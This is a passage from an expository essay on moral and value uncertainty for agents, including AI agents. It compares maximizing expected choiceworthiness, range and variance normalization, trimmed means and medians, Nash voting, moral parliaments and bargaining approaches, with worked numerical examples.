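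Armstrong thinks people fear one-sided action because they know things about their own values that the example leaves out. He doesn't conclude that such action is generally safe, but he gives conditions under which the fear would be misplaced. One is that the agent maximizes the average over its reward functions instead of maximizing only the most probable one. The robot would act the same way under either policy, but the policies lead to different actions when a good compromise is available.

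The true reward function must also be among the candidates, and the learning process must not penalize it for being complicated. Human values are probably complicated, and learning methods often favour simple explanations. If the true reward came out ahead only one time in ten, its advocate would expect 100 turns out of 1,000 from a robot that backed the likelier reward, so she would demand a share instead. Armstrong thinks this condition is the hardest to meet.

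Another condition is that the candidates have comparable scales. It is much easier to raise a variable that records whether people are flourishing than to make them flourish, so a robot that averages raw scores may put all its effort into the variable. Armstrong says rescaling removes this problem, although every standard method introduces small distortions.

The last condition is that the reward functions account for any diminishing returns. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun isn't as good as one with both, and a linear reward function can't represent that. A commenter on Armstrong's essay pointed out that the agent may not know how quickly returns diminish, in which case the candidates whose returns diminish most slowly will dominate the average. Armstrong again suggested rescaling. Another commenter, Rohin Shah, noted that the whole argument assumes the robot can't learn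 more about which reward is true.

Even if every condition holds, it isn't clear why the agreement should still count once the credences are known. Armstrong grants that the losing advocate would then object. In a real agreement, we could reply that she had accepted the risk in return for a chance of winning. But nobody offered her that chance, because the robot had its credences from the start and the right-hand reward was always the less likely one.

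Political philosophers have a similar dispute about the original position, in which people choose principles for a society without knowing who they will be in it. *Decision under normative uncertainty* notes that uncertainty about value has the same formal structure. Harsanyi thought people in that position would maximize average welfare, while John Rawls thought they would protect whoever ended up worst off. Armstrong's advocates reach their agreement only if they reason like Harsanyi, so the argument can't persuade anyone who rejects risk neutrality.

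On the other hand, the losing advocate is imaginary, and the robot doesn't wrong her by going left. The real danger is that the right-hand reward is the true one and the robot achieves nothing. MEC already weighs that possibility at its probability of 49.9 percent.

### Gambles and compromises

Kaczmarek and colleagues think an agent with moral doubts should look for the best compromise between its hypotheses rather than the best gamble. They cite MacAskill, who has elsewhere compared moral uncertainty to making decisions for a society whose members disagree.

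In a society, there are good reasons to want a compromise even if another option gives everyone higher expected welfare. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve describe a choice between giving two people 20 units of welfare each and holding a lottery that gives one of them 31 and the other 10. The lottery gives each person an expected welfare of 20.5, but someone who cares about equality may still prefer 20 each, because the lottery is certain to leave one person far worse off than the other. It is hard to find an equivalent reason to compromise between hypotheses, because a low score for H2 leaves nobody worse off unless H2 is true.

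Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe James, who has a fixed sum to give and is unsure how relieving poverty compares in value with improving animal welfare. They report that people in his position often strongly want to divide the money, even where returns seem linear. Nash bargaining can justify dividing it, but it equally justifies a weighted coin toss to decide which cause gets the whole sum. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would be content with the coin toss.

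We can use a coin toss to separate three things an agent might care about. Suppose the agent gives two hypotheses equal credence and can choose A, toss a fair coin between A and B, or split its resources between them. Splitting is slightly inefficient, so it scores 4.9 under either hypothesis.

| What the agent cares about | Its ranking |
|---|---|
| Expected value | A and the toss tie, then the split |
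| Giving each hypothesis a fair chance | The toss, then the split, then A |
| What each hypothesis finally gets | The split, then A and the toss tie |

An agent that wants to give each hypothesis a fair chance prefers the toss to A. Yet both give it a 50% chance of achieving 10 and a 50% chance of achieving nothing. The only difference is whether the outcome depends on a coin or on which hypothesis is true. The agent must therefore think that moral risk is worse than ordinary risk, contrary to the first premise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss a similar pair of options and conclude that this kind of caution is undesirable. In 2019 they tentatively preferred a version of MEC to bargaining, but in the published version of their paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they leave open which is better.

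An agent that cares about the final outcome under each hypothesis can accept the first premise. It dislikes the toss and A equally, because either may achieve nothing, and it will give up 0.1 to avoid that risk. This seems closest to what James wants. But the toss is better than the split under both hypotheses, so by choosing the split the agent violates unanimity and is more cautious than any view of value it considers possible.

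Makins's account offers one way to defend that choice. If being rational means pursuing one's own ends, and James wants above all to be sure of having done some good, then splitting the money is a sensible way to get what he wants. He would still have to admit that he is splitting the money for his own assurance, and that doing so involves a loss according to both of his moral views.

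## Rescaling and trimming the scores

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the exchange rates between hypotheses. *Normalization* sets those rates by rescaling each hypothesis's scores to a common spread before the agent adds them. Trimming instead discards the most extreme scores and leaves the rest unchanged. Both are meant to stop an unlikely hypothesis from deciding a choice just because its scores are large.

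### Range and variance

In 2000 the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed that an agent should treat the best option as equally good on every hypothesis and the worst as equally bad. Under this *range normalization*, each score becomes

(score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

so the scores on every hypothesis run from 0 to 1. *Variance normalization*, which MacAskill and colleagues prefer, uses the average and standard deviation of a hypothesis's scores across the options:

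(score − average score) / standard deviation

The table applies range normalization to the running example with the H2 scores multiplied by 100 and 5 percent credence in H2.

| Option | Score on H1 | Score on H2 | Rescaled H1 | Rescaled H2 | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| B | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| C | 8 | 800 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

The agent chose B before rescaling and now chooses A. It would choose A whatever the multiplier on H2, because the division cancels the multiplier. Variance normalization gives the same ranking. The standard deviation is about 4.3 on H1 and 432 on H2, so this method also shrinks H2 a hundredfold relative to H1.

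The division also cancels modest multipliers. When H2's scores were ten times larger, the agent chose C under MEC, which looked like a reasonable hedge. After normalization, the agent chooses A instead. It hedges only if its credence in each hypothesis is at least 20 percent, as in the original example.

### Equal say

Lockhart compared his rule to an election in which every vote counts equally, however strongly the voters feel. MacAskill and colleagues call this idea *equal say*, meaning that across a wide range of decisions, a hypothesis's influence should depend only on its credence. They illustrate it with total utilitarianism and average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by average wellbeing. If the two theories assign the same value to changes in a world with one person, the total view determines almost every real choice about population, because real populations number in the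 billions. The average view determines almost every choice if the values are instead matched in worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people.

Range normalization doesn't reliably ensure equal influence, because it depends only on the scores of the best and worst options. Suppose there are a hundred options. H1 permits half of them and forbids the rest, while H2 rates one as excellent, one as terrible and the other 98 as exactly halfway between. After range normalization, the standard deviation is 0.5 on H1 and 0.07 on H2, so H1 has far more influence over most choices. Variance normalization corrects this by stretching the H2 scores about sevenfold relative to the H1 scores.

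MacAskill and colleagues give a more extreme case. Sophie has 1 percent credence in an absolutist theory that forbids all lying, and the rest in a version of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion lives saved. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. If she normalizes by range across all possible options, a lie is as bad on absolutism as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on utilitarianism. She should then tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001 percent. Range normalization is meant to prevent an unlikely theory from dominating the decision, but here it causes that domination.

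MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give two arguments for normalizing the variance of the scores. The first is that a hypothesis that scores every option the same has no influence on the choice, so they measure a hypothesis's influence by its distance from the nearest such hypothesis. If we treat the scores as the coordinates of a point, the straight-line distance to the nearest point with equal coordinates is proportional to the standard deviation. The second argument concerns how much a small increase in a hypothesis's credence would improve the agent's choice, as scored by that hypothesis. Only variance normalization makes this improvement the same for all hypotheses.

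Each argument depends on a choice of measure. If we measure distance by the largest gap between coordinates, the first argument supports range normalization. If we count only how often extra credence changes the choice, not how much better the new choice is, the second supports equalizing the average gap between pairs of options. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord favour variance normalization because it is the only method that both arguments can support. However, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an online essay about the same research, reports that the work found no clearly best normalization.

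### Dividing resources after rescaling

Normalization doesn't stop Jane from giving everything to one charity. Let x be the share of her fortune that goes to deworming, and p her credence in the theory that favours it. Range normalization turns the scores on that theory into x and the scores on the other into 1 − x, so the expected score is

p × x + (1 − p) × (1 − x) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1) × x

This is still a straight line. At 51 percent credence it slopes upward, so Jane gives everything to deworming. Variance normalization has the same result if she gives equal weight to every possible division.

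Her choice no longer depends on the exchange rate, which is an improvement. Doubling the scores on the soup kitchen theory no longer makes her switch charities. But when two linear hypotheses conflict completely, as here, a normalizing agent does exactly what My Favourite Theory recommends, so the robot with 50.1 percent credence in the left-hand reward still goes left and stays there.

Rescaling matters more if returns diminish on one hypothesis but not on the other. In the $100 trillion example, the agent with even credences spent $400 on the hypothesis with square-root returns and the rest on the linear one. After range normalization, it spends $25 trillion on the square-root hypothesis. After variance normalization, again with equal weight on every division, it spends $37.5 trillion. These are compromises, but they disappear quickly as credences change. Under range normalization, an agent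 with two-thirds credence in the square-root hypothesis spends the whole $100 trillion on it, despite having one-third credence in the linear one.

### Ignoring real differences in stakes

Baker objects that equal say makes an agent insensitive to stakes. He imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and in Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion that is modelled on the hero of *The Big Lebowski* and advises people to take it easy. It seems clear that she should devote far more of her time and money to helping others than to bowling and drinking white Russians, since little is at stake if Dudeism is true. But after normalization, Dudeism has as much influence as Singer's view. If she has to choose one way of life or the other, a credence of 51 percent in Dudeism is enough to make her choose it.

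With only two options, both kinds of normalization make the gap between the options the same size for every hypothesis that prefers one of them. The agent then adds up the credence on each side and chooses the side with more. Makins's lottery winner would give everything to her family, because she has 60 percent credence in the family view. The calculation would not reflect that her choice makes a difference of 990 points on the impartial view and only 20 on the family view.

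MacAskill and colleagues accept that an agent can't be unfair to a theory, as it could be to a person, and should represent the theory's stakes as they are. They recommend normalization only when two hypotheses have no true exchange rate, because then there is no fact about which has higher stakes for the agent to ignore. This answers Baker, but normalization then can't prevent fanaticism when the exchange rate is known. Baker's objection still applies fully to a more ambitious use that MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord leave open, in which an agent rescales even comparable hypotheses to limit the influence of fanatical ones.

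They also distinguish *narrow* normalization, which rescales the scores separately for each decision, from *broad* normalization, which gives the hypotheses the same average spread across all the decisions an agent might face. Suppose an agent gives H1 and H2 equal credence and faces two kinds of decision equally often. On H1, the options differ by 1 point in the first kind and 9 in the second, while on H2 they differ by 5 in both. Narrow normalization makes every conflict between H1 and H2 a tie. Broad normalization doesn't change these scores, because the average difference is already 5 on each hypothesis, so when the two conflict, the agent follows H2 in the first kind of decision and H1 in the second.

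Broad normalization therefore preserves differences in stakes between decisions, but not a difference that holds across all of them. On Singer's view nearly every decision about money is important, while on Dudeism almost nothing is. Equalizing their averages would remove the difference that Baker wants the agent to respect.

Leicht's *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness* (2023) proposes a method meant to keep more sensitivity to stakes. Each hypothesis gets the same number of points, say 100, which are divided among the options in proportion to its scores. In Leicht's example, an agent chooses between a world of a trillion people with a wellbeing of 100 each and a world of a hundred people with 101 each. Nearly all the points go to the larger world under total utilitarianism, while the split is almost even under average utilitarianism. The method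 therefore favors the larger world if the agent's credence in total utilitarianism is above about half a percent. But two options can't differ by more than 100 points under any hypothesis, which limits the influence of an absolutist theory. Leicht concedes that this also limits the influence of theories on which the stakes really are enormous.

His method also depends on where each scale puts its zero. In the original running example, C gets 44 points on each hypothesis, and the agent chooses it at even credences. If we add 100 to every score on H2, the points on H2 become 31 for A, 35 for B and 34 for C, and the agent switches to A. Leicht suggests that when a hypothesis has no fixed zero, the choice of zero can represent its stakes, but making that choice is no easier than choosing an exchange rate.

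### Which options count

Adding an option that nobody would choose can change a normalized ranking. Suppose the agent has even credences and starts with the original options, then discovers option D, which is terrible according to H2.

| Option | Score on H1 | Score on H2 | Expected without D | Expected with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
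| D | 0 | −90 | | 0 |

The last two columns use range normalization. Including D widens the range on H2 from 10 to 100, so the 8-point gap between A and C on H2 normalizes to 0.08 instead of 0.8. The agent therefore switches from the compromise to A, the best option on H1. Because D scores so low on H2, H2 has less influence on the choice among the other three options. Variance normalization produces the same switch.

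Variance normalization is also sensitive to how finely the agent describes its options. MacAskill and colleagues give an example with four options that score 18, 16, 6 and 0 on one theory and 10, 4, 4 and 22 on another. Both sets of scores have a variance of 54. If the agent notices two equivalent ways to carry out the last option and counts them separately, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2. Normalization then shrinks the second theory's scores relative to the first's. An agent with 39 percent credence in the first theory would have chosen the last option, but it chooses the first option once it counts the two ways separately.

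Their remedy is a *measure*, which assigns each option a size so that all the sizes add up to one. Splitting an option also splits its size, so the variance stays the same. A measure also lets the agent normalize some theories that have no best or worst option, provided extreme scores are rare enough. The heavy-tailed scores from the earlier section don't meet this condition, because their variance is infinite.

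For broad normalization, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest taking the sizes from the agent's most basic prior probabilities of facing each set of options. Two people with the same moral credences and the same choice could then have to act differently because they started with different expectations about which choices they would face.

In the book, MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer narrow normalization, partly because nobody knows how a theory's scores vary over every conceivable option. The article argues instead for broad normalization, partly because every narrow method can give circular advice. For example, when Ursula compares her options in pairs, narrow normalization just counts credence, so her preferences form the same circle as under My Favourite Option. MacAskill and colleagues reply in the book that they doubt anyone could exploit such a circle to take her money.

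Choosing a different normalization would not avoid the dependence on options altogether. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that irrelevant alternatives can affect the result of any normalization that always selects options on the Pareto frontier and doesn't simply follow one hypothesis.

### Trimming the extremes

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, think large differences in scale can be real and we can't simply normalize them away. One of their examples is the prohibition on torture in international law, which holds whatever the consequences. They leave the scores as they are and use a method other than averaging to combine them.

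Their example is FROBO, a firefighting robot in a burning building. A collapsed person lies behind an open door on the right and will die without FROBO's help. Four people live behind a closed door on the left, and there is a 50 percent chance that they are home. FROBO has time for only one room. Utilitarianism favours the left room, where FROBO can expect to save two lives. A duty-based (deontological) theory favours the right room, because it gives FROBO an absolute duty to save someone it can see is in immediate danger.

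| Room | Utilitarianism (99 percent) | Deontology (1 percent) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

Under MEC, FROBO goes right, just as it would if it were certain of deontology, which it considers almost certainly false. Deontology adds 90 points to the right room's lead, and utilitarianism subtracts only 0.99.

Szabo and colleagues use this case to motivate a graded definition of fanaticism. They call a group of hypotheses *dominant* if it alone produces the same ranking as all the hypotheses together, while the remaining hypotheses produce a different one. Dominance is sometimes harmless, as when a hypothesis with 1 percent credence breaks a tie between two others. A rule is *k-fanatical* if, whatever hypotheses and options the agent starts with, we could add dominant hypotheses with a total credence of at most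 k. A rule that is k-fanatical for every k, however small, is *Pascalian*.

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) is provably Pascalian, because we can always add a hypothesis with stakes high enough to outweigh the rest. The worst-case rule is also Pascalian, because we can add a hypothesis whose scores are all lower than any existing score.

The *k-trimmed mean* does better. For each option, the agent drops the hypotheses that score it lowest, stopping before their total credence exceeds k. It does the same with the hypotheses that score it highest, then averages the remaining scores. With k = 0.1, FROBO drops deontology for both rooms, compares −1 with −2, and goes left. Szabo and colleagues prove that this rule is fanatical at every credence above k, but not at credences up to k.

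The change at k is abrupt. FROBO still ignores deontology at 10 percent credence, but at 11 percent it can't drop deontology without removing too much credence, so deontology counts in full. The left room then scores about −1,101 and the right about −112, so FROBO goes right.

Their other rule ranks options by their *weighted median*. An option's weighted median is the score with at most half the credence on hypotheses that score the option higher and at most half on hypotheses that score it lower. They prove that the median is not fanatical at any credence below one half.

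### What the median ignores

Once a hypothesis has more than half the credence, its score for each option is the median. The agent then chooses the option that scores highest on that hypothesis and ignores the others, however high the stakes would be if one of them were true. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that this "may seem a steep price to avoid fanaticism".

Using the median also produces one-sided action in cases where MEC leads to hedging. In the original running example, an agent with 55 percent credence in H1 chooses the compromise under MEC but chooses A under the median, as it would under My Favourite Theory. If an option scores 10 under six of ten equally likely hypotheses and minus a million under the other four, its median score is higher than that of an option that scores 9 under all ten.

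The next table returns to the running example with the H2 scores multiplied by 100, and shows which option each rule selects.

| Rule | 5 percent credence in H2 | 15 percent | 45 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEC | B | B | B |
| MEC after range or variance normalization | A | A | C |
| Trimmed mean, k = 0.1 | A | B | B |
| Weighted median | A | A | A |

Only normalization ever selects the compromise, C. Trimming changes which hypothesis the agent follows, but the agent still acts as if it were certain of that hypothesis.

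With more hypotheses, dividing resources can give the highest median score even when MEC ranks all the options equally. Suppose there are three equally likely hypotheses, and under each one only money given to a different charity has value. The median score is the middle of the three shares, which is largest when two charities get half each and the third gets nothing. With five hypotheses, it is largest when three charities get a third each and two get nothing.

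Like the worst-case rule, the median and the trimmed mean can rank options differently after we add a constant to every score on one hypothesis. Suppose option X scores 0, 1 and 9 on three equally likely hypotheses, and option Y scores 2 on all three. Y has the higher median. If we add 10 to both options' scores on the first hypothesis, the medians become 9 for X and 2 for Y, and the ranking reverses. MEC ranks X above Y in both cases.

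Szabo and colleagues suggest that moderate trimming is probably the best compromise, but leave the exact amount to future work. Some limit is unavoidable, because a rule that isn't fanatical must stop responding to increases in the stakes beyond some point.

### Adjusting credences and ranking theories

More recent proposals change the credences or avoid adding scores. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, let an agent's credence in a theory vary between options, depending on how reliable the theory is in the circumstances. In one example, FROBO is in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. The left room contains insulin that may save many diabetics if the blockade continues, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. FROBO lacks the time and computing power to predict reliably whether the blockade will continue, so Szabo and Modgil multiply the weight of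 utilitarianism by 0.1 for the left room and leave it unchanged for the right.

This adjustment can make the agent reject an option that every theory prefers. Suppose the agent starts with even credences, and the left room scores 10 on utilitarianism and 2 on deontology, while the right room scores 9 and 1. Both theories favour the left room. But the adjustment cuts the credence in utilitarianism to about 9 percent for that room, so its expected score is only 2.7, compared with 5 for the right room. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of rules, including MEC, violates unanimity in this way. They don't think this is necessarily a flaw, and they compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. The adjustment does not remove fanaticism from MEC, because it never reduces a credence to zero, so a theory with high enough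 stakes can still decide the choice.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) ranks moral theories by priority instead of adding their scores. The planner considers a lower-ranked theory only when the higher-ranked ones don't settle the choice. If two theories have the same rank, it compares each plan's possible outcomes using a system of arguments and counterarguments. In the main example, the planner should steal insulin under a utilitarian theory and wait under an absolutist one. Neither theory can outweigh the other by having larger scores, so the planner needs no exchange rate between them. But if utilitarianism ranks first, even the smallest gain in welfare justifies the theft, however wrong it is under the absolutist theory.

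## Voting and bargaining between hypotheses

Ranking theories by priority avoids exchange rates, but lower-ranked theories can never override the top one. Voting and bargaining also avoid exchange rates, and they allow compromise. The agent imagines a representative for each value hypothesis, gives the representatives power in proportion to its credences in the hypotheses, and does what they would decide.

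### Agents trained to vote

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained agents of this kind in small simulated grids based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone intervenes at another person's expense. In one version, the agent can push a large man onto the track to stop the trolley, flip a switch that sends it toward two other people, or do nothing and let it hit X people. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while deontology counts only harm the agent causes and treats pushing as much worse than flipping the switch.

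| Option | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Flip the switch, hitting two | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing, hitting X | −X | 0 |

When X is large, the switch is the obvious compromise, because it is nearly the best option under utilitarianism and far from the worst under deontology.

Their first method, *Nash voting*, gives each theory its own neural network as a voter. All voters have the same budget, which they spend on votes for or against actions. Each learns by trial and error to maximize the total score on its own theory. The agent weights the votes by its credences and takes the action with the highest total. It pushed the man when utilitarianism had more credence and did nothing when deontology did. Apart from minor artefacts, it never flipped the switch.

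With a single decision to make, Nash voting gives the same results as My Favourite Theory, and it ignores stakes in the same way. Suppose the credences are 0.51 in utilitarianism and 0.49 in deontology, and each voter has a budget of 1. The utilitarian voter spends everything on pushing. If the deontological voter spends a share s against pushing and the rest in favour of the switch, pushing gets 0.51 − 0.49s and the switch gets 0.49 − 0.49s. Pushing stays 0.02 ahead whatever s is. In a simpler version with only two options, the theory with more credence won however many people were on the track.

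Neither voter had a reason to save any of its budget, since there was nothing else to spend it on. Ecoffet and Lehman then gave the agent two trolley problems in a row with one budget for both, without revealing how many people the second would endanger. The voters saved some of their budget when the first problem had low stakes. In the three-option version, the agent sometimes flipped the switch if its voters had trained without knowing which theory they would face. The failure to compromise therefore comes partly from tactical voting.

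Their second method, variance voting, calculates the votes directly from variance-normalized scores, which rules out tactical voting. This method produced the compromise. If we apply it to the table as a single choice with X = 10, the agent flips the switch at any credence in utilitarianism between about 0.23 and 0.88. With X = 3, the range is 0.32 to 0.59.

But adding an option that nobody wants can change which option variance voting selects. In another version of the trolley case, the switch sends the trolley toward one person, and the agent can also trigger a "doomsday" that harms a great many people.

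| Option | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Flip the switch, hitting one | −1 | −1 |
| Do nothing, hitting X | −X | 0 |
| Trigger doomsday | −300 | −10 |

The agent never triggered doomsday, but with that option available it did nothing in many cases where it would otherwise have flipped the switch. For a rough idea of the effect, suppose the agent faces only this decision, with X anywhere from 1 to 10, although Ecoffet and Lehman average the variance over all the situations the agent meets. Without doomsday, the agent flips the switch at X = 10 if its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.37, and adding doomsday raises that threshold to 0.78. As with option D in the earlier example, the threshold rises because doomsday multiplies the spread of the utilitarian scores by about 54 but that of the deontological scores by only 9.

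Nash voting was unaffected. Ecoffet and Lehman relate this trade-off to Arrow's theorem, which implies that a deterministic voting rule can't both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options, unless one predetermined voter always decides the outcome. They considered deleting options that every theory rejects, but a third theory that favoured doomsday, however little credence it had, would bring that option back.

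A further version shows a problem that arises when agents act in several steps. The agent must lie to a guard before it can push the man. Lying is mildly wrong under deontology and neutral under utilitarianism, so lying without then pushing has no benefit under either. An agent trained with a standard method often did this. The method calculated the utilitarian value of the lie as if utilitarianism would also determine the next action, but deontology outweighed utilitarianism at that step. Ecoffet and Lehman fixed this by scoring each action according to what the agent would actually do next.

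These demonstrations use very simple worlds, with one training run for each variant. Where the results kept shifting, Ecoffet and Lehman picked the plot that seemed closest to an equilibrium. Nash voting never stabilized when the agent faced two three-option problems in a row.

Later work involves language models. One system, AMULED, uses them for ethical decisions under moral uncertainty. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that self-rewarded moral argument makes language models "decisive but pliable", which would be a poor combination in an agent meant to balance several views.

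### The moral parliament

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that an agent could settle moral doubts through an imaginary parliament. Newberry and Ord developed the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). Each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it, and they negotiate before they vote. Newberry and Ord suggest that the delegates act as if a lottery will pick the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, so that even a large majority has a reason to bargain with a small minority. After the vote, the agent skips the lottery and takes the option with the most votes. Real politicians would learn to expect this, but the agent can stipulate that the imaginary delegates believe in the lottery.

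In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing dinner. She has 40 percent credence that only human welfare matters, which favours the pork pie, and 30 percent that vertebrate welfare matters too, which favours linguine with clams. She has 10 percent credence that all animals matter, which favours lentil curry, and 20 percent in a ban on pork, which allows the linguine or the curry. My Favourite Theory selects the pie, and My Favourite Option selects the linguine. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably agree on the curry, since none would strongly object to it. This is a guess about how the delegates would negotiate, and different procedures could lead to a different choice.

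They also argue that a parliament can choose compromises that MEC would never select, but their preferred voting rule doesn't make this likely. In the running example at even credences, each side expects 5 from a lottery between A and B, so delegates who care about expected scores would refuse the lowered C, which scores 4 on both. They would accept the original C, which scores 8 on both, at the same credences where MEC selects it.

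### Shares and contracts

Kaczmarek and colleagues give bargaining a more exact form. They begin with Proportionality, which divides Jane's fortune in line with her credences. Applied literally, this rule is reckless because it ignores how the separate uses combine. An agent following it would divide the bricks between two flooded mineshafts, and every animal would drown. In Procreation, Jane would spend half her money funding births and the other half preventing them. Proportional splitting also never funds a good second choice, since each share goes to the option that one hypothesis ranks highest.

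Representatives who know each other's preferences can still fail to reach an outcome they both prefer. In Procreation at even credences, each representative controls half the money. If the anti-natalist representative's half goes to contraception, the total utilitarian representative gets a score of 0 by spending hers on fertility and −3.5 by spending it on malaria nets. If the other half goes to nets, fertility gives her 6.5 and nets give 3. She does better with fertility either way, and the anti-natalist representative likewise does better with contraception. They end up dividing the money evenly between fertility and contraception, although both would rather give everything to nets.

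*Moral Marketplace Theory* lets them make contracts. Each representative owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the credence in her hypothesis. She may spend it as she likes, and she signs a contract only if it improves on what would happen without one. With two representatives, the theory selects the option a that maximizes the product of their gains:

(CW₁(a) − CW₁(d)) × (CW₂(a) − CW₂(d))

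Here d is the *disagreement point*, or fallback, which in this theory means that each representative spends her own share on her favourite use. The formula is the *Nash bargaining solution*. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash showed that it is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- Rescaling one side's scores makes no difference.
- No other option is better for one side and at least as good for the other.
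- Sides in identical positions do equally well.
- Removing an option that the rule wouldn't have chosen changes nothing.

The product tends to be larger when the gains are equal. For example, gains of 4 and 4 have a product of 16, while gains of 2 and 6 have a product of 12.

In Procreation at even credences, the fallback scores 0 on both theories. With shares f for fertility, c for contraception and m for malaria nets, the product is

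(10f − 10c + 3m) × (−10f + 10c + 3m) = 9m² − 100(f − c)²

This is largest when m is 1, so Jane gives everything to nets. MEC gives the same result, but the two rules allocate her money differently when one theory has considerably more credence. The next table shows the percentages under each rule.

| Credence in total utilitarianism | Plain proportional split | Moral Marketplace Theory | MEC |
|---|---|---|---|
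| 50% | 50 fertility, 50 contraception | 100 nets | 100 nets |
| 60% | 60 fertility, 40 contraception | 12 fertility, 88 nets | 100 nets |
| 80% | 80 fertility, 20 contraception | 56 fertility, 44 nets | 100 fertility |
| 95% | 95 fertility, 5 contraception | 89 fertility, 11 nets | 100 fertility |

Under the marketplace theory, Jane moves her money gradually instead of all at once, and gives everything to fertility only if she is certain of total utilitarianism.

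Multiplying every score on one theory by ten also multiplies the product by ten, so the choice stays the same. This prevents a common form of fanaticism. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor who has almost no faith in a religion but accepts that, if it is true, saving a soul is astronomically better than saving a life. MEC may require her to give everything to a charity that converts people, while the marketplace theory gives that charity at most a tiny share. However, the marketplace theory has the same insensitivity to stakes that Baker criticized in normalization. For example, someone evenly split between Singer's view and Dudeism could spend half her money on leisure.

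The theory is also less demanding than MEC. Suppose George has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car, and a malaria charity asks for the money. Common-sense morality permits him to give but doesn't require it, while Singer's view requires it. Giving isn't wrong on either view, so even a small credence in Singer's view seems to oblige George to give everything. In the marketplace, the common-sense representative is indifferent between the charity and the car. George may therefore give everything, or give only a share equal to his credence in Singer's view and put the rest toward the car.

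### Choices that cannot be divided

There is no useful way to share the bricks in the case of the flooded mineshafts, which Kaczmarek and colleagues call Mining Safari. They suppose that the agent is evenly split between Peter Singer's view, on which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's, on which a canary's life counts a quarter as much.

| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view | Expected |
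|---|---|---|---|
| Save the 10 giraffes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Save the 20 canaries | 20 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Block neither shaft | 16 | 8 | 12 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MEC favours saving the canaries over blocking neither shaft by 12.5 to 12, and a convinced follower of Singer would make the same choice. Yet blocking neither shaft achieves 80 percent of the best possible score on each view, while saving the canaries achieves only 50 percent on Kagan's.

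To apply the marketplace theory here, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each representative a lottery ticket. Her chance of deciding for the agent equals the credence in her hypothesis, and she can make contracts before the draw. Without a contract, the expected scores are 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft raises the scores to 16 and 8, so the representatives agree to block neither, which is also the Nash solution.

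The case is a fairly weak objection to MEC because the margin is only half a point. MEC would itself select the compromise of blocking neither shaft at any credence in Singer's view between 0.25 and 0.43, and at even credences it ranks another option only slightly higher.

The lottery becomes disturbing when the representatives have nothing to trade. Suppose an agent can stop a trolley from killing two people by pushing a man with a heavy backpack in front of it. The agent has 10 percent credence in a theory that requires the push and 90 percent in one that forbids it. One representative wants the push to be as likely as possible and the other as unlikely as possible, so they make no deal, and the lottery leaves a 10 percent chance that the agent kills the man. Kaczmarek and colleagues are divided, with one finding randomizing plausible and another finding it wildly unattractive.

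Ecoffet and Lehman also object to holding a lottery at every step. If only a theory with 0.1 percent credence favours shutting down the internet forever, an agent that has this option at every step has a 63 percent chance of taking it within a thousand steps, and will almost certainly take it eventually. The agent could instead hold a single lottery over complete plans. But there could still be many draws, because many teams might deploy such agents and any change in an agent's credences would seem to require a new lottery.

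Kaczmarek and colleagues' second version of the theory avoids random action in the same way as the moral parliament. The representatives bargain as if the lottery will take place, and the agent then does whatever the lottery would be most likely to select. The agent doesn't push the man. In Mining Safari, if the contracts can include lotteries, the agent blocks neither shaft when its credence in Singer's view is between about 0.24 and 0.76, a much wider range than under MEC. But when there are only two options and two opposed hypotheses, the agent follows the hypothesis with more credence, so its action is completely one-sided even at 51 percent.

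### If the talks fail

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a different version of the Nash formula, in which credences determine bargaining power. With credence p in H1, the agent maximizes

(CW₁(a) − CW₁(d))^p × (CW₂(a) − CW₂(d))^(1−p)

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several fallbacks for when the hypotheses' imaginary representatives fail to agree. One is a lottery that picks a single hypothesis to determine the choice, with each hypothesis's chance equal to its credence. Another assigns each hypothesis its worst available score, and a third is doing nothing. There is no fact about what imaginary representatives would do without an agreement, so they look for a fallback that leads to sensible choices.

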